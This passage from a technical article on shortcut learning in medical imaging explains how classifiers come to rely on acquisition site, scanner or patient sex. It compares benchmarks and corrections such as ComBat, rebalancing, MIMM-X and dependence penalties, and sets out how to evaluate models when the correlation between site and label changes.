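| Attribute | Confounding Index | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
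| Handedness | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Sex | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Site | 0.54 | 0.02 |

They compared age groups that each spanned three years. The index was clearly above zero even for groups about two years apart, and it exceeded 0.6 for groups 11 years apart. IQ differences of up to about 15 points had almost no effect, but larger differences had one.

Some autism studies recruit only right-handed people, which shrinks the sample. The index suggests that this precaution was unnecessary for this task and classifier, but that pooling scans from different sites without adjustment, as many studies do, is dangerous.

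The same kind of classifier could tell two sites apart with an AUROC of 0.99, yet the index for site was only 0.54. The classifier relied heavily on site only when site and disease label were substantially correlated in the training data.

The calculation for sex shows how quickly the sample shrinks. The collection includes only 142 autistic females, and about 150 people of both sexes were left after matching on IQ, site and age. The brain measurements are also summaries that software extracted from the scans. A deep network trained on the scans themselves might respond differently.

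Deep networks can pick up scanner settings from MRI images. *SpurBreast* (2025), a breast MRI data set curated for experiments on shortcuts, includes training data in which the label is correlated with the scanner's magnetic field strength, which affects the whole image. Networks trained on these data did well on validation images with the same correlation and poorly on unbiased test images.

### Frozen encoders in pathology

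The design takes little compute with a frozen encoder, because the researcher passes each image through the encoder once and then retrains only the small classifier on top. PathoROB, a public benchmark by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, uses this design for encoders of microscope slides. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, dates the PathoROB paper to June 2026. The benchmark covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), which uses it to evaluate ten encoders.

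PathoROB's controlled experiment uses logistic regression to predict tissue type from the encoder's output. Across the training sets, Cramér's V between tissue type and medical centre rises from 0 to 1, while the size of the set and the shares of each class and centre stay fixed. Each classifier is tested separately on a balanced set of images from the training centres and on images from new centres. The first test isolates the shortcut better, because performance at a new centre also depends on how well the classifier performs on unfamiliar images.

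PathoROB summarises the result as the average percentage drop in balanced accuracy from its value at V = 0. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, reran the experiment on 20 encoders and pointed out a flaw in this score. A fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 both count as a drop of about 17%. In a two-class task, the first classifier has lost everything it had above chance, and the second has lost only 35% of it. Their alternative divides each change by the starting performance above chance:

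normalised change at V = (accuracy at V − accuracy at 0) / (accuracy at 0 − chance)

They averaged this over V from 0 to 1. They also extended the experiment to four encoders that summarise a whole slide at once. For this they used 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, with 250 for each combination of centre and label. They trained at 11 values of V, using 400 slides for training and validation each time, and tested on the two original centres and on 324 biopsies from a separate collection.

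| Encoder | Average normalised change, original centres | Average normalised change, new collection |
|---|---|---|
| MOOZY | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| PRISM | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −24.5% | −10.7% |

On the original centres, classifiers using Prov-GigaPath lost about a quarter of their above-chance performance on average, nearly four times as much as those using MOOZY. Prov-GigaPath's normalised loss of 10.7% on the new collection is much less informative, because its balanced accuracy there was only 0.548 at V = 0, which makes the loss about half a percentage point. PathoROB's original score gives a drop of 1.2%. Normalising corrects the flaw in that score but magnifies noise when starting performance is close to chance, so readers need the starting value with either score.

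Grisi and colleagues also looked for a way to predict these losses without training classifiers. For each image, they measured the average distance in the encoder's output to the five nearest images of the same tissue type from other centres, and to the five nearest images of other tissue types from the same centre. If the second distance is shorter, the encoder groups that image more by centre than by biology. They divided the difference between the two distances by their sum to get a margin between −1 and 1. On a set of 20,400 lymph-node images, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for the encoder Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH.

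Encoders with higher margins lost less performance as V rose. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on the three PathoROB data sets when the test images came from the training centres, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from new ones. PathoROB's own Robustness Index, which refines a score that de Jong and colleagues introduced in 2025, counts the same two kinds of neighbour within a fixed number of nearest images. It predicted the losses about as well, even though it excluded more than half of the lymph-node images because they had no neighbour of either kind among those images.

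Readability can be informative when it is measured by nearest neighbours. On the lymph-node images, encoders had lower margins when a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the centre better (rank correlation −0.94). Such a classifier succeeds when the centre dominates the distances between images, whereas a trained probe can succeed by finding a faint trace of the centre. The correlation compares encoders, so it does not show whether any particular classifier uses the centre.

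The choice of site label can make the experiment impossible. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a large public collection of slides from more than 140 institutions. Each of its site codes stands for one institution and one cancer type (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, 2026). If a researcher treats these codes as sites, every site has a single cancer type and the researcher cannot change V. Grouping the codes by institution can supply the missing combinations of site and cancer type. One of PathoROB's data sets has four cancer types from each of four TCGA centres, with 360 images for every combination.

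### Whole slides and the area under the curve

Most clinical questions concern a whole slide, which is far too large for an encoder of small image patches to process at once, so a second network, the aggregator, combines the patches into one prediction. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the centre's influence persists after this step. They combined six frozen encoders with two aggregators on four tasks: one in skin cancer, two in breast cancer and one in lung cancer. Each task had two classes and two centres.

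They trained at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with ten random training sets at each value, and kept the test sets at V = 0. Performance generally fell as V rose. They plotted balanced accuracy against the training V and summarised each curve by the area under it. Because V runs from 0 to 1, this area is the average balanced accuracy over the range.

ABMIL, the simpler of the two aggregators, had the larger average area for five of the six encoders and was ahead by 1.18 percentage points overall. The encoder mattered more on some tasks. For distinguishing two types of breast cancer, the areas with ABMIL were 88.8% for CONCH and 85.7% for KEEP, both pretrained on images paired with text, and between 61.7% and 67.2% for the other four encoders.

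Carretero and colleagues then applied ComBat, a widely used correction that estimates how each centre shifts and stretches the encoder's output and removes those differences. ComBat lowered the area in 34 of the 48 combinations of encoder, aggregator and task and raised it in the other 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points.

The 48 results are not independent, because each task supplies 12 of them from the same slides. ComBat raised the area in nine of 12 cases on CAMELYON16, where the task was to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, but in only five of 36 on the other three tasks. The biggest loss, 8.5 points, was in distinguishing the two types of breast cancer, where the data set has only 39 slides of the rarer type, or about eight per test fold. The results are good evidence that ComBat is unreliable as a general remedy, but weaker evidence that it usually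 does harm.

At high V, ComBat may remove signs of disease along with signs of the centre. When V = 1, all the training slides of one class come from one centre, so the difference between the centres is also the difference between the classes. A correction estimated from those slides alone cannot separate the two.

A smaller area does not always mean that a model relies more on site. Suppose a classifier's balanced accuracy falls steadily from 90% at V = 0 to 80% at V = 1, which gives an area of 85%. If a correction changes this to a constant 84%, the area shrinks by one percentage point even though the training correlation no longer has any effect. ComBat might have lowered some of the 34 areas by reducing accuracy at V = 0 while flattening the curve.

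The area can also hide why a result is poor. With ABMIL, KEEP's area on CAMELYON16 was 54.8%. A steady decline from 59.5% to 50% would produce that figure, and so would a collapse from 88% to 50% by V = 0.25 with no recovery. In the first case, the classifier could hardly find the cancer to begin with, so a developer would look for a better encoder. In the second, it was good at the task but extremely sensitive to the correlation, so a developer would balance the training data.

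The starting performance and the drop at each V distinguish these cases and let developers focus on the correlations they expect. The area gives equal weight to training sets with V above 0.75, which are uncommon in practice, and those with V below 0.25.

### Joining the two designs in a grid

Varying the correlation in both training and testing reveals a further limitation of a test set with V = 0. Bender and colleagues varied both for their two photoacoustic devices, using nine training correlations and nine test correlations. In the resulting grid, each row is the performance curve of one trained model, and each column is a companion experiment that fixes the test set and varies the training correlation.

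The table gives the AUROCs for training sets in which disease was more common on device 2, with device 2 as site 1. The last column is calculated from A12 and A21.

| Training φ | Test φ same as training | Test φ = 0 | A12 (test φ = +1) | A21 (test φ = −1) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
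| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The second column shows the result a developer would see on an ordinary held-out set. This result improves as the models get worse at recognising the disease. At a training φ of 0.25, it is the same as for the model trained on balanced data.

The AUROC on the balanced test set also changes little at that point, falling only from 0.77 to 0.74. Reliance on the device raises A12 and lowers A21, and on a balanced set the gain offsets much of the loss. The gap between A12 and A21 is far more sensitive because the two changes add up. Studies that test only at V = 0 can therefore miss the early stages of shortcut learning. Reporting results for each of the four cells, or for the two opposed pairs as Ferrari and colleagues do, avoids this without further training.

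Bender and colleagues describe the bias as "already evident" at a training φ of 0.25. The AUROC results narrowly support this. The published intervals imply a 95% range for the slope of roughly 0.02 to 0.26, and the result is almost the same when disease is more common on device 1. The slope of balanced accuracy is less clear, at about 0.15 when disease is more common on device 1 but only 0.06 in the other direction, where the range includes zero. All these figures come from the same 64 test patients.

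The grid is enough to calculate the Confounding Index. After Ferrari and colleagues' adjustment for the size of the steps in b, the area between A12 and A21 is 0.65 when disease is more common on device 2 and 0.59 when it is more common on device 1. Both directions pass the monotonicity check, so the index is the larger value, 0.65. This is higher than the 0.54 for site in the autism study, but the two kinds of hardware can't be ranked from these values because the tasks and classifiers are too different.

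At a training φ of 1, the models in both directions classified every test patient by device, so balanced accuracy was 0.50 for both. Unexpectedly, the AUROC on the balanced test set was 0.50 when all the diseased training patients had been on device 2, but 0.61 when they had all been on device 1. By the AUROC formula for two sites, the average AUROC within a device was 0.50 in the first case and 0.72 in the second. The second model therefore still ranked patients partly by disease. Balanced accuracy could not show this because the device determined which side of the cut-off each patient fell on.

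Bender and colleagues tuned their training settings, such as the learning rate, only on balanced data and then used the same settings at every other φ. This keeps the training method constant, but it may favour the balanced models. A developer who tuned the settings at φ = 0.5 might get a different curve.

They think the models learned the shortcut at such a low correlation because the device was much easier to recognise than the disease. That agrees with Ferrari and colleagues' simulations, and it means that a φ of 0.25 is not a general threshold. A model might tolerate a stronger correlation if the differences between devices were subtler or the disease were easier to see.

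A φ of 0.25 is easy to overlook. In the photoacoustic training set, it meant that 30 of 48 people on one device had the disease, compared with 18 of 48 on the other. Bender and colleagues warn that chance alone can produce such imbalances in small studies. If 40 people are assigned to two devices at random, φ will be at least 0.25 in either direction roughly one time in ten.

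## Judging whether a correction worked

Developers who find a steep slope can try to correct the model by rebalancing the training data, penalising the network for using site, or retraining only part of it. To judge the result, an evaluator compares the performance curves from before and after the correction. Any remaining dependence on site is the residual shortcut reliance.

The evaluator should test the corrected and uncorrected models on the same patients, at the same values of φ, and with the same shares of diseased images and of images from site 1. The evaluator should set these patients aside before anyone trains either model, choose both cut-offs by the same rule, and train with each method several times from different random starting values. Müller and Berens trained their uncorrected retina model five times, and its AUROC on the inverted test set averaged 0.74 with a standard deviation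 of 0.15. With that much variation, comparing one run of each method could easily have made a useless correction look good.

The report should give each model's level and slope, with paired bootstrap intervals for the differences. If the data allow, a third model trained on a balanced set of the same size is a useful reference because it indicates how much performance a correction could recover.

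Some corrections adjust the images or the network's output to remove differences between sites, as ComBat does in pathology. The evaluator has to set such an adjustment before testing and keep it the same for every test set. If the software re-estimated each site's average from every test set, the adjustment would change with φ, because a site's average depends on its proportion of disease cases. Accuracy within each cell would then change, and the formulas for the curve would no longer hold.

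### Why a flat curve is not enough

A model that guesses has a slope of zero, so a correction can flatten the curve by destroying the model's ability to detect disease. The table starts from the toy model that uses both site and signs of disease, and gives five possible results of correcting it. All figures are balanced accuracies with equal shares.

| Result | Site and disease agree | Site and disease conflict | Level | Slope | Better than before when | Likely meaning |
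|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 0.175 | | |
| Flatter and higher | 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 0.025 | φ is below 0.33 | The correction worked |
| Flatter, same level | 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 0.025 | φ is below 0 | Site matters less, but overall skill is unchanged |
| Flatter and lower | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | φ is below −0.43 | The correction removed signs of disease along with signs of site |
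| Flat at chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | never | The correction destroyed the model |
| Same slope, higher | 100% | 65% | 82.5% | 0.175 | always | The model recognises disease better, but site still affects its performance as much |

The sixth column comes from the point where the two lines cross:

φ at the crossing = (level before − level after) / (slope after − slope before)

For the flatter and lower result, this is (0.775 − 0.70) / (0 − 0.175), or −0.43. A correction helps at every φ only if it raises accuracy both where site and disease agree and where they conflict. Even a good correction usually loses some accuracy where they agree, so its value depends on φ where the model will be used.

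Random errors also flatten a curve. If a faulty correction made the toy model answer at random on half of the images, its accuracy would be 72.5% where site and disease agree and 55% where they conflict. This would halve both the slope and the level's margin above 50%, which would fall from 27.5 points to 13.75. A correction that removes site information and preserves disease information should shrink the slope by a much larger proportion than it shrinks that margin.

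### MIMM-X and a model that guessed

Feature disentanglement is a family of corrections that make a network store information about disease and site in separate parts of its output. One part predicts the disease and the other predicts the site, and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between them. The diagnosis uses only the disease part.

*MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended MIMM, an earlier method of this kind, to handle several shortcuts at once. One network was trained to classify people as under 51 or over 57 from a slice of a brain MRI scan. In training, 90% of each age group had the sex and source study that the team had assigned to that group, which gives a φ of about 0.8 for each shortcut. The validation set kept these correlations and the inverted set reversed them.

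| Accuracy | Validation | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 96.3% | 70.2% | 27.2% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 96.2% | 73.4% | 41.7% |
| MIMM (one shortcut at a time) | 74.4% | 58.9% | 45.7% |
| MIMM-X without its two additions | 46.3% | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| Full MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 87.3% | 81.9% |

Fay and colleagues counted a correction as successful if accuracy did not drop between the validation set and the inverted set. The stripped-down MIMM-X lacked a module that weights the shortcuts and a rule that stops the easier tasks, recognising sex and source study, from dominating training. It met the criterion because its accuracy rose by 7.7 points, but it was barely better than chance on any of the three sets.

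MIMM is a less obvious failure. It dropped 28.7 points from the validation set to the inverted set, 58% less than the uncorrected model's drop of 69.1 points. But its margin above chance on the balanced set was also 56% smaller than the uncorrected model's, at 8.9 points compared with 20.2. Replacing more than half of the uncorrected model's answers with random guesses would have had a similar effect.

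Full MIMM-X clearly worked, but the comparison with rebalancing is closer than the paper suggests. Fay and colleagues ranked MIMM-X first because it had the smallest drop and the highest accuracy on the inverted set. It beat rebalancing there by 0.9 points, or about five of the 538 images. Rebalancing led by 4.7 points on the balanced set, or about 83 of 1,760 images. If accuracy changes steadily between the two sets, rebalancing is more accurate until φ falls to about −0.7. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing more than tripled the size of the training set, which increases computing time, although the extra images were copies.

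In the third experiment, the networks had to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays after training on data that linked fluid to the patient's sex. Accuracy on the balanced set (φ = 0) was almost the same for the uncorrected model (71.5%), rebalancing (71.4%) and MIMM-X (72.9%). But accuracy fell from the validation set to the inverted set by 28.0 points for the uncorrected model, 4.8 for rebalancing and 11.5 for MIMM-X. An evaluator who tested only on the balanced set would have concluded that neither correction did much.

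### Ten methods compared

Müller and Berens's benchmark, published in February 2026, compares ten methods on images of handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. The team trained the networks at a φ of about 0.9 and tested them on original, balanced and inverted sets, the last with a φ of about −0.9.

The benchmark includes an uncorrected network and one trained on rebalanced data, in which images from the rare cells appear several times. Four other methods change the training objective:

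- An adversarial classifier tries to predict the attribute from the network's output, and the network learns to make it fail.
- Distance correlation is a measure of dependence that is zero only if two sets of numbers are independent.
- MINE uses a second network to estimate mutual information, which is also zero only under independence.
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ.

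The team tested each of the four methods alone and combined with rebalancing. The last column of the table shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the patient's sex from the part of the network's output that predicts the disease. Guessing would give 50%.

| AUROC | Chest X-ray, balanced | Chest X-ray, inverted | Retina, balanced | Retina, inverted | Sex readable from disease part |
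|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial classifier | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 54% |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 52% |
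| MINE + rebalancing | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 50% |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 82% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 60% |

For chest X-rays, each method had the same AUROC on the original test set as on the balanced set. For retinal images, all ten methods had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 on the original test set, which contained no artificial filter effect.

For chest X-rays, rebalancing, MINE, and distance correlation with rebalancing kept almost all of their performance when the correlation reversed, and raised the level by 0.09. MMD alone made the curve flatter but lower. The drop between the balanced and inverted tests shrank from 0.33 to 0.25, but the level fell from 0.79 to 0.74.

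Müller and Berens recommend combining distance correlation with rebalancing. The combination's advantage over rebalancing alone is clearest for the retinal scans, where the shortcut was an artificial filter. For the patient's sex, the only natural attribute in the benchmark, the two methods differ by 0.01 on the inverted set, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05 between runs. MINE did as well without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train on the chest X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for the combination and 2 for rebalancing alone.

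The last column is a poor guide to which corrections worked. The classifier identified sex much more accurately after rebalancing (67%) than after MINE (52%), yet the two corrections had almost the same AUROC on the inverted set. In the digit data set, the shortcut was the thickness of the writing. With MMD and rebalancing, the classifier identified it with 98% accuracy, up from 80% for the uncorrected network. The AUROC on the inverted set was still 0.97, so the network encoded the shortcut more clearly than before but barely used it.

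### Why a penalty can conflict with the data

The distance correlation penalty did little for chest X-rays until the researchers added rebalancing, probably because disease and sex were correlated in the training data. Perfect predictions of both would have a correlation of 0.9, so the penalty would raise the loss even when the network was right. After rebalancing, correct predictions of disease and sex are uncorrelated, so the penalty no longer conflicts with accuracy.

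Tan and colleagues derive a condition that avoids this problem. It requires the model's output to be independent of site among patients with the same label, rather than across all patients. The scores for diseased patients must then have the same distribution at both sites, and so must the scores for healthy patients. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore the same at each site, and the slope is zero.

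A different problem with MMD, as Müller and Berens used it, is that it doesn't enforce independence between the two parts of the output. The penalty compares only their overall distributions, so two identical parts would incur no penalty, even though each could be predicted perfectly from the other. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did badly because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

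### An earlier benchmark with a usable slope

The 2026 benchmark covers only half of the curve because it has no chest X-ray test set with the training correlation. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) used the same chest X-ray collection with a larger network and included a validation set at the training φ of 0.9. The slopes below are calculated from its AUROCs.

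| AUROC | φ = +0.9 | φ = 0 | φ = −0.9 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.458 | 0.29 |
| Distance correlation | 0.983 | 0.830 | 0.534 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial classifier | 0.955 | 0.849 | 0.674 | 0.16 |
| MINE | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.877 | 0.03 |
| Rebalancing | not reported | 0.900 | 0.798 | |

MINE reduced the slope by almost 90% and raised the level by 0.12. But it had the lowest AUROC on the validation set, so a developer who chose a model by that measure, as is usual, would have rejected it.

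With AUROCs at φ, 0 and −φ, an evaluator can also estimate how well a model ranks patients of the same sex. Subtracting the AUROC at 0 from the average of the other two and dividing by φ² gives a coefficient, and the AUROC at 0 minus this coefficient is the within-sex AUROC. It is about 0.91 for the uncorrected model and 0.94 for MINE. The uncorrected model could therefore already recognise fluid quite well, and the correction mainly stopped the patient's sex from overriding the signs of fluid. The estimate is rough because the validation images came from the training collection and the others from the test collection.

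Müller and colleagues left out the validation result for rebalancing because they had rebalanced the data before splitting it, so the result was not comparable with the others. Copying images before a split can also put the same image in both the training and the validation set. Splitting the patients before rebalancing or copying avoids both problems.

The two benchmarks' results agree on which methods work and which fail for chest X-rays, but they are not independent evidence because the benchmarks share a data set, an attribute and two researchers. Three members of the MIMM-X team also worked on the 2024 benchmark.

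### Gains depend on the training correlation

Müller and Berens also trained their methods on data with weaker and stronger correlations and tested them on the inverted set. For the digits, no method improved much on the uncorrected network when 85% or less of the training data followed the shortcut (φ = 0.7 with equal shares). At 95%, most methods gained 5 to 10 points of AUROC, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. For the retinal images, gains appeared at around 90% to 93% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%.

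These gains are measured against an uncorrected model that was itself getting worse, so a growing gain doesn't mean that the correction works better in absolute terms. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 40 to 50 points means that the uncorrected retina model had fallen to 0.6 or lower. If a correction makes no difference at a moderate φ, the uncorrected model may have relied little on the shortcut.

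The threshold also varies with the attribute. For chest X-rays, several methods already helped when 70% to 85% of the training data followed the shortcut. A developer should therefore test a correction both at the φ of the actual training data and at an extreme value, where differences between methods are easier to see.

### DeconDTN-Toolkit and the meaning of "worst group"

Tan and colleagues' DeconDTN-Toolkit makes the same kind of comparison for text. Its main experiments detect drug abuse in clinical notes from two institutions, predict in-hospital deaths for patients admitted by two routes, and detect hate speech in text from two sources. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on data with log α = −0.6 and tested it at log α values from −1 to 1. If site 1 is the source with more positive cases in training, φ is 0.6 in training and runs from about +0.82 to −0.82 in testing.

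They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy in the group where the model does worst. The groups are almost certainly the two sources, since an appendix describes metrics calculated for each source and for the worst one. The published results also change steeply with α, which could not happen if the groups were the four cells, because a fixed model's accuracy within each cell stays the same as α changes.

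With equal shares, accuracy at a source is a straight line in φ. For site 1 it is:

accuracy at site 1 = (1 + φ)/2 × sensitivity at site 1 + (1 − φ)/2 × specificity at site 1

The lower of two such lines is either straight or bends once. Plotting it against log α adds little curvature over this range, since a line that is exactly straight in φ still fits with an R² of 0.99. Tan and colleagues report R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 for the three data sets and conclude that α is a strong indicator of performance under a changed correlation. For a fixed model, though, most of that fit follows from arithmetic. The fitted line predicts performance at a new α only if the notes within each cell stay the same, which the fit does not test.

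The five training runs for each data set differed widely in accuracy when the correlation between site and label was reversed, and accuracy at the training correlation did not predict which runs would do well. An evaluator therefore cannot use an ordinary held-out score to find the run that relies least on the acquisition site.

The table gives worst-source accuracy on the reversed test set, where log α = +0.6.

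| | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Upsampling (repeating images or notes from rare cells) | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Downsampling (discarding them from common cells) | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| LISA, the best of 15 more complex methods | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The other complex methods averaged between 0.56 and 0.60. LISA blends pairs of training examples, and the runner-up, DFR, retrains the last layer on a balanced subset. Tan and colleagues note that both involve balanced sampling, so rebalancing may explain much of their advantage.

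When predicting deaths in hospital, even the best methods were right for only 47% of patients from the worse source, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Rebalancing reduced the loss of accuracy for these patients but did not produce a usable classifier. The difference between upsampling and downsampling is too small to matter, given standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05 between runs.

### Do not tune the correction on the test

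Most corrections have adjustable settings, such as the strength of a penalty. A developer who tries 20 settings and keeps the one with the flattest curve is partly selecting for luck. With 16 test patients per cell, the slope has a standard error of about 0.054. If all 20 settings had the same true slope and their errors were unrelated, the chosen setting would look about 0.10 flatter than it was. If the models made mostly the same mistakes, it would still look about 0.05 flatter.

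A larger test set reduces this error, but tuning on inverted data also reveals the direction of the change. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tuned this way in an early study, *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). They combined chest X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and trained networks to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the diseased patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from the NIH. They reversed this link in the test set and in the validation set they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Their results therefore apply to corrections tuned with advance knowledge that the link will reverse.

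Even with this help, the corrections recovered little of the lost performance. Over ten runs, the uncorrected network averaged an AUROC of 0.70, and the best correction, which scrambled the edges of the training images, raised it to 0.77. A network trained and tested without any link between site and disease scored 0.93, but on a different test set, so the 0.23 gap between it and the uncorrected network reflects both the training data and a harder test.

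Viviano and colleagues had expected to judge corrections by saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In a second experiment, the angle of the X-ray was the shortcut for pneumonia. One correction raised the AUROC on the reversed test set from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap between the saliency maps and the areas that experts had marked fell from 0.05 to 0.02. An evaluator who relied on the maps would have rejected the correction. However, it also lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60 when the training data contained no shortcut.

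Tuning on data with the training correlation has the opposite fault, because it favors settings that leave the shortcut in place. Tan and colleagues tuned this way, which may have put some of the complex methods at a disadvantage to rebalancing, which has no penalty strength to tune. The tuning rule does not explain why the uncorrected networks failed. Their accuracy on the reversed data never came close to their accuracy at the training correlation at any point in training, so choosing the best stopping point in hindsight would not have closed the gap.

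It is safer to choose the setting with the best level on separate validation patients, drawn from all four cells and reweighted to φ = 0. The evaluator then runs the stress test once. If the rarest cell is too small to divide, the developer can use cross-validation, choosing the settings for each part of the data without looking at that part. The result then describes the training method instead of one finished model.

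### When rebalancing is impossible

Rebalancing did well in all these comparisons, but it needs training images for every combination of site and disease label. If every diseased patient comes from site 1 and every healthy one from site 2, there are no images of the other two combinations to copy, and a correction needs another source of information.

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect heart failure in patients with acute respiratory failure. They built training sets in which an attribute such as age or sex matched the diagnosis perfectly. To correct for this, they first trained the whole network to recognise a second disease, pneumonia, on data without that link, then retrained only the last layer on heart failure. With age as the shortcut, the AUROC on a test set with no link between age and heart failure rose from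 0.66 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.77) to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92).

The intervals overlap because the test set had only 111 patients. But all the models were tested on the same patients, so Jabbour and colleagues could compare AUROCs within each bootstrap sample, and they found a significant improvement. Part of the improvement could have come from the corrected network's extra chest X-ray data. To check this, they gave another network extra pretraining on two large chest X-ray collections, then retrained all its layers on the biased data. This network did worse than the corrected one.

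Their test set gives only a level of performance, but they also calculated how well the heart-failure score ranked patients by the attribute itself, for instance older above younger. On a balanced test set, a model that uses only signs of disease should get an AUROC of about 0.5 for this ranking, provided that the disease looks alike in both groups. The correction moved the AUROC toward 0.5 for age, sex and body mass index.

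The method depends on a second disease that is not linked to the same attribute. To test this, Jabbour and colleagues applied two strengths of blur to the X-rays and varied the correlation between blur and pneumonia. Small correlations did little harm, but as the correlation approached +1 or −1, the correction lost most of its benefit when the blur was fairly easy to detect.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, corrected a model through its internal concepts. The model's task was to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did.

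The researchers passed the images through a frozen network and trained a simple classifier on its output. To estimate the direction in that output that corresponds to a drain, they subtracted the average for images without drains from the average for images with them. They then penalized the classifier for changing its answer along that direction. In another version, a language model picked out internal features that looked like drains or other irrelevant cues, so nobody had to label drains to find the direction.

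Accuracy in the worst of the four cells was 33.3% without a correction and 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. The penalties closed most of that gap, and some versions based on the language model's choices matched or exceeded the balanced classifier. Both versions used 600 additional images that included all four cells, and the team chose its settings on validation patients with known drain status. The correction therefore needed examples of the combinations missing from the training data.

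Here the groups are the four cells, so worst-group accuracy does not depend on φ. But it is noisy when cells are small, and the test set had only 25 patients per cell. If a classifier's true accuracy were 60% in every cell, the lowest of the four measured accuracies would average about 50%, because chance usually puts at least one cell below its true accuracy. Fel and colleagues averaged three training runs, but all three used the same 100 test patients, so the averaging did not reduce this error much. The gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients in a cell of 25.

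## When the slope misleads

A model's curve can slope for reasons other than a shortcut, and it can stay flat even when the model uses one. The results in the four cells often show which explanation is more likely. The table gives invented examples. Its slopes are for balanced accuracy on test sets that are half diseased and half from site 1.

| Situation | Sensitivity, site 1 / site 2 | Specificity, site 1 / site 2 | Slope |
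|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives every image from site 1 a higher score | 85% / 65% | 65% / 85% | 0.10 |
| Diseased patients at site 1 are sicker | 90% / 70% | 80% / 80% | 0.05 |
| Site 1 labels borderline cases as diseased and site 2 labels them as healthy | 77% / 90% | 90% / 77% | −0.07 |
| Images from site 1 are clearer | 90% / 80% | 90% / 80% | 0 |
| The model recognises portable scanners, which both sites use mostly for diseased patients | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 0 |

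Only the models in the top and bottom rows use a shortcut.

### Sicker patients at one site

A hospital can receive most of a city's severe cases because it is the best equipped to treat them, as Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues (2020) describe in *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases*.

Severe disease is usually easier to see. Suppose a model uses only signs of disease and detects 95% of severe cases and 45% of mild ones. If 90% of diseased patients at site 1 have severe disease, compared with 50% at site 2, the model's sensitivity is 90% at site 1 and 70% at site 2. If specificity is the same at both sites, the slope is 0.05. Performance does fall as φ falls, because the test sets contain fewer severe cases, but the model has no shortcut to correct.

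A slope that comes entirely from sensitivity suggests a difference in case mix rather than reliance on site, because a model that gives all images from site 1 higher scores would also raise more false alarms there. This check is not conclusive, because the patients without the disease may also differ between sites. At a referral centre, many of them have other conditions that look similar on an image, which lowers specificity. Case mix alone can then produce both higher sensitivity and more false alarms.

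The remedy is to record how severe the disease is in patients who have it and what other diagnoses the remaining patients have, then reweight the images so that both sites have the same mix. In the example, if the weights make severe cases half of the diseased patients at each site, sensitivity is 70% at both and the slope disappears.

### Different labelling rules

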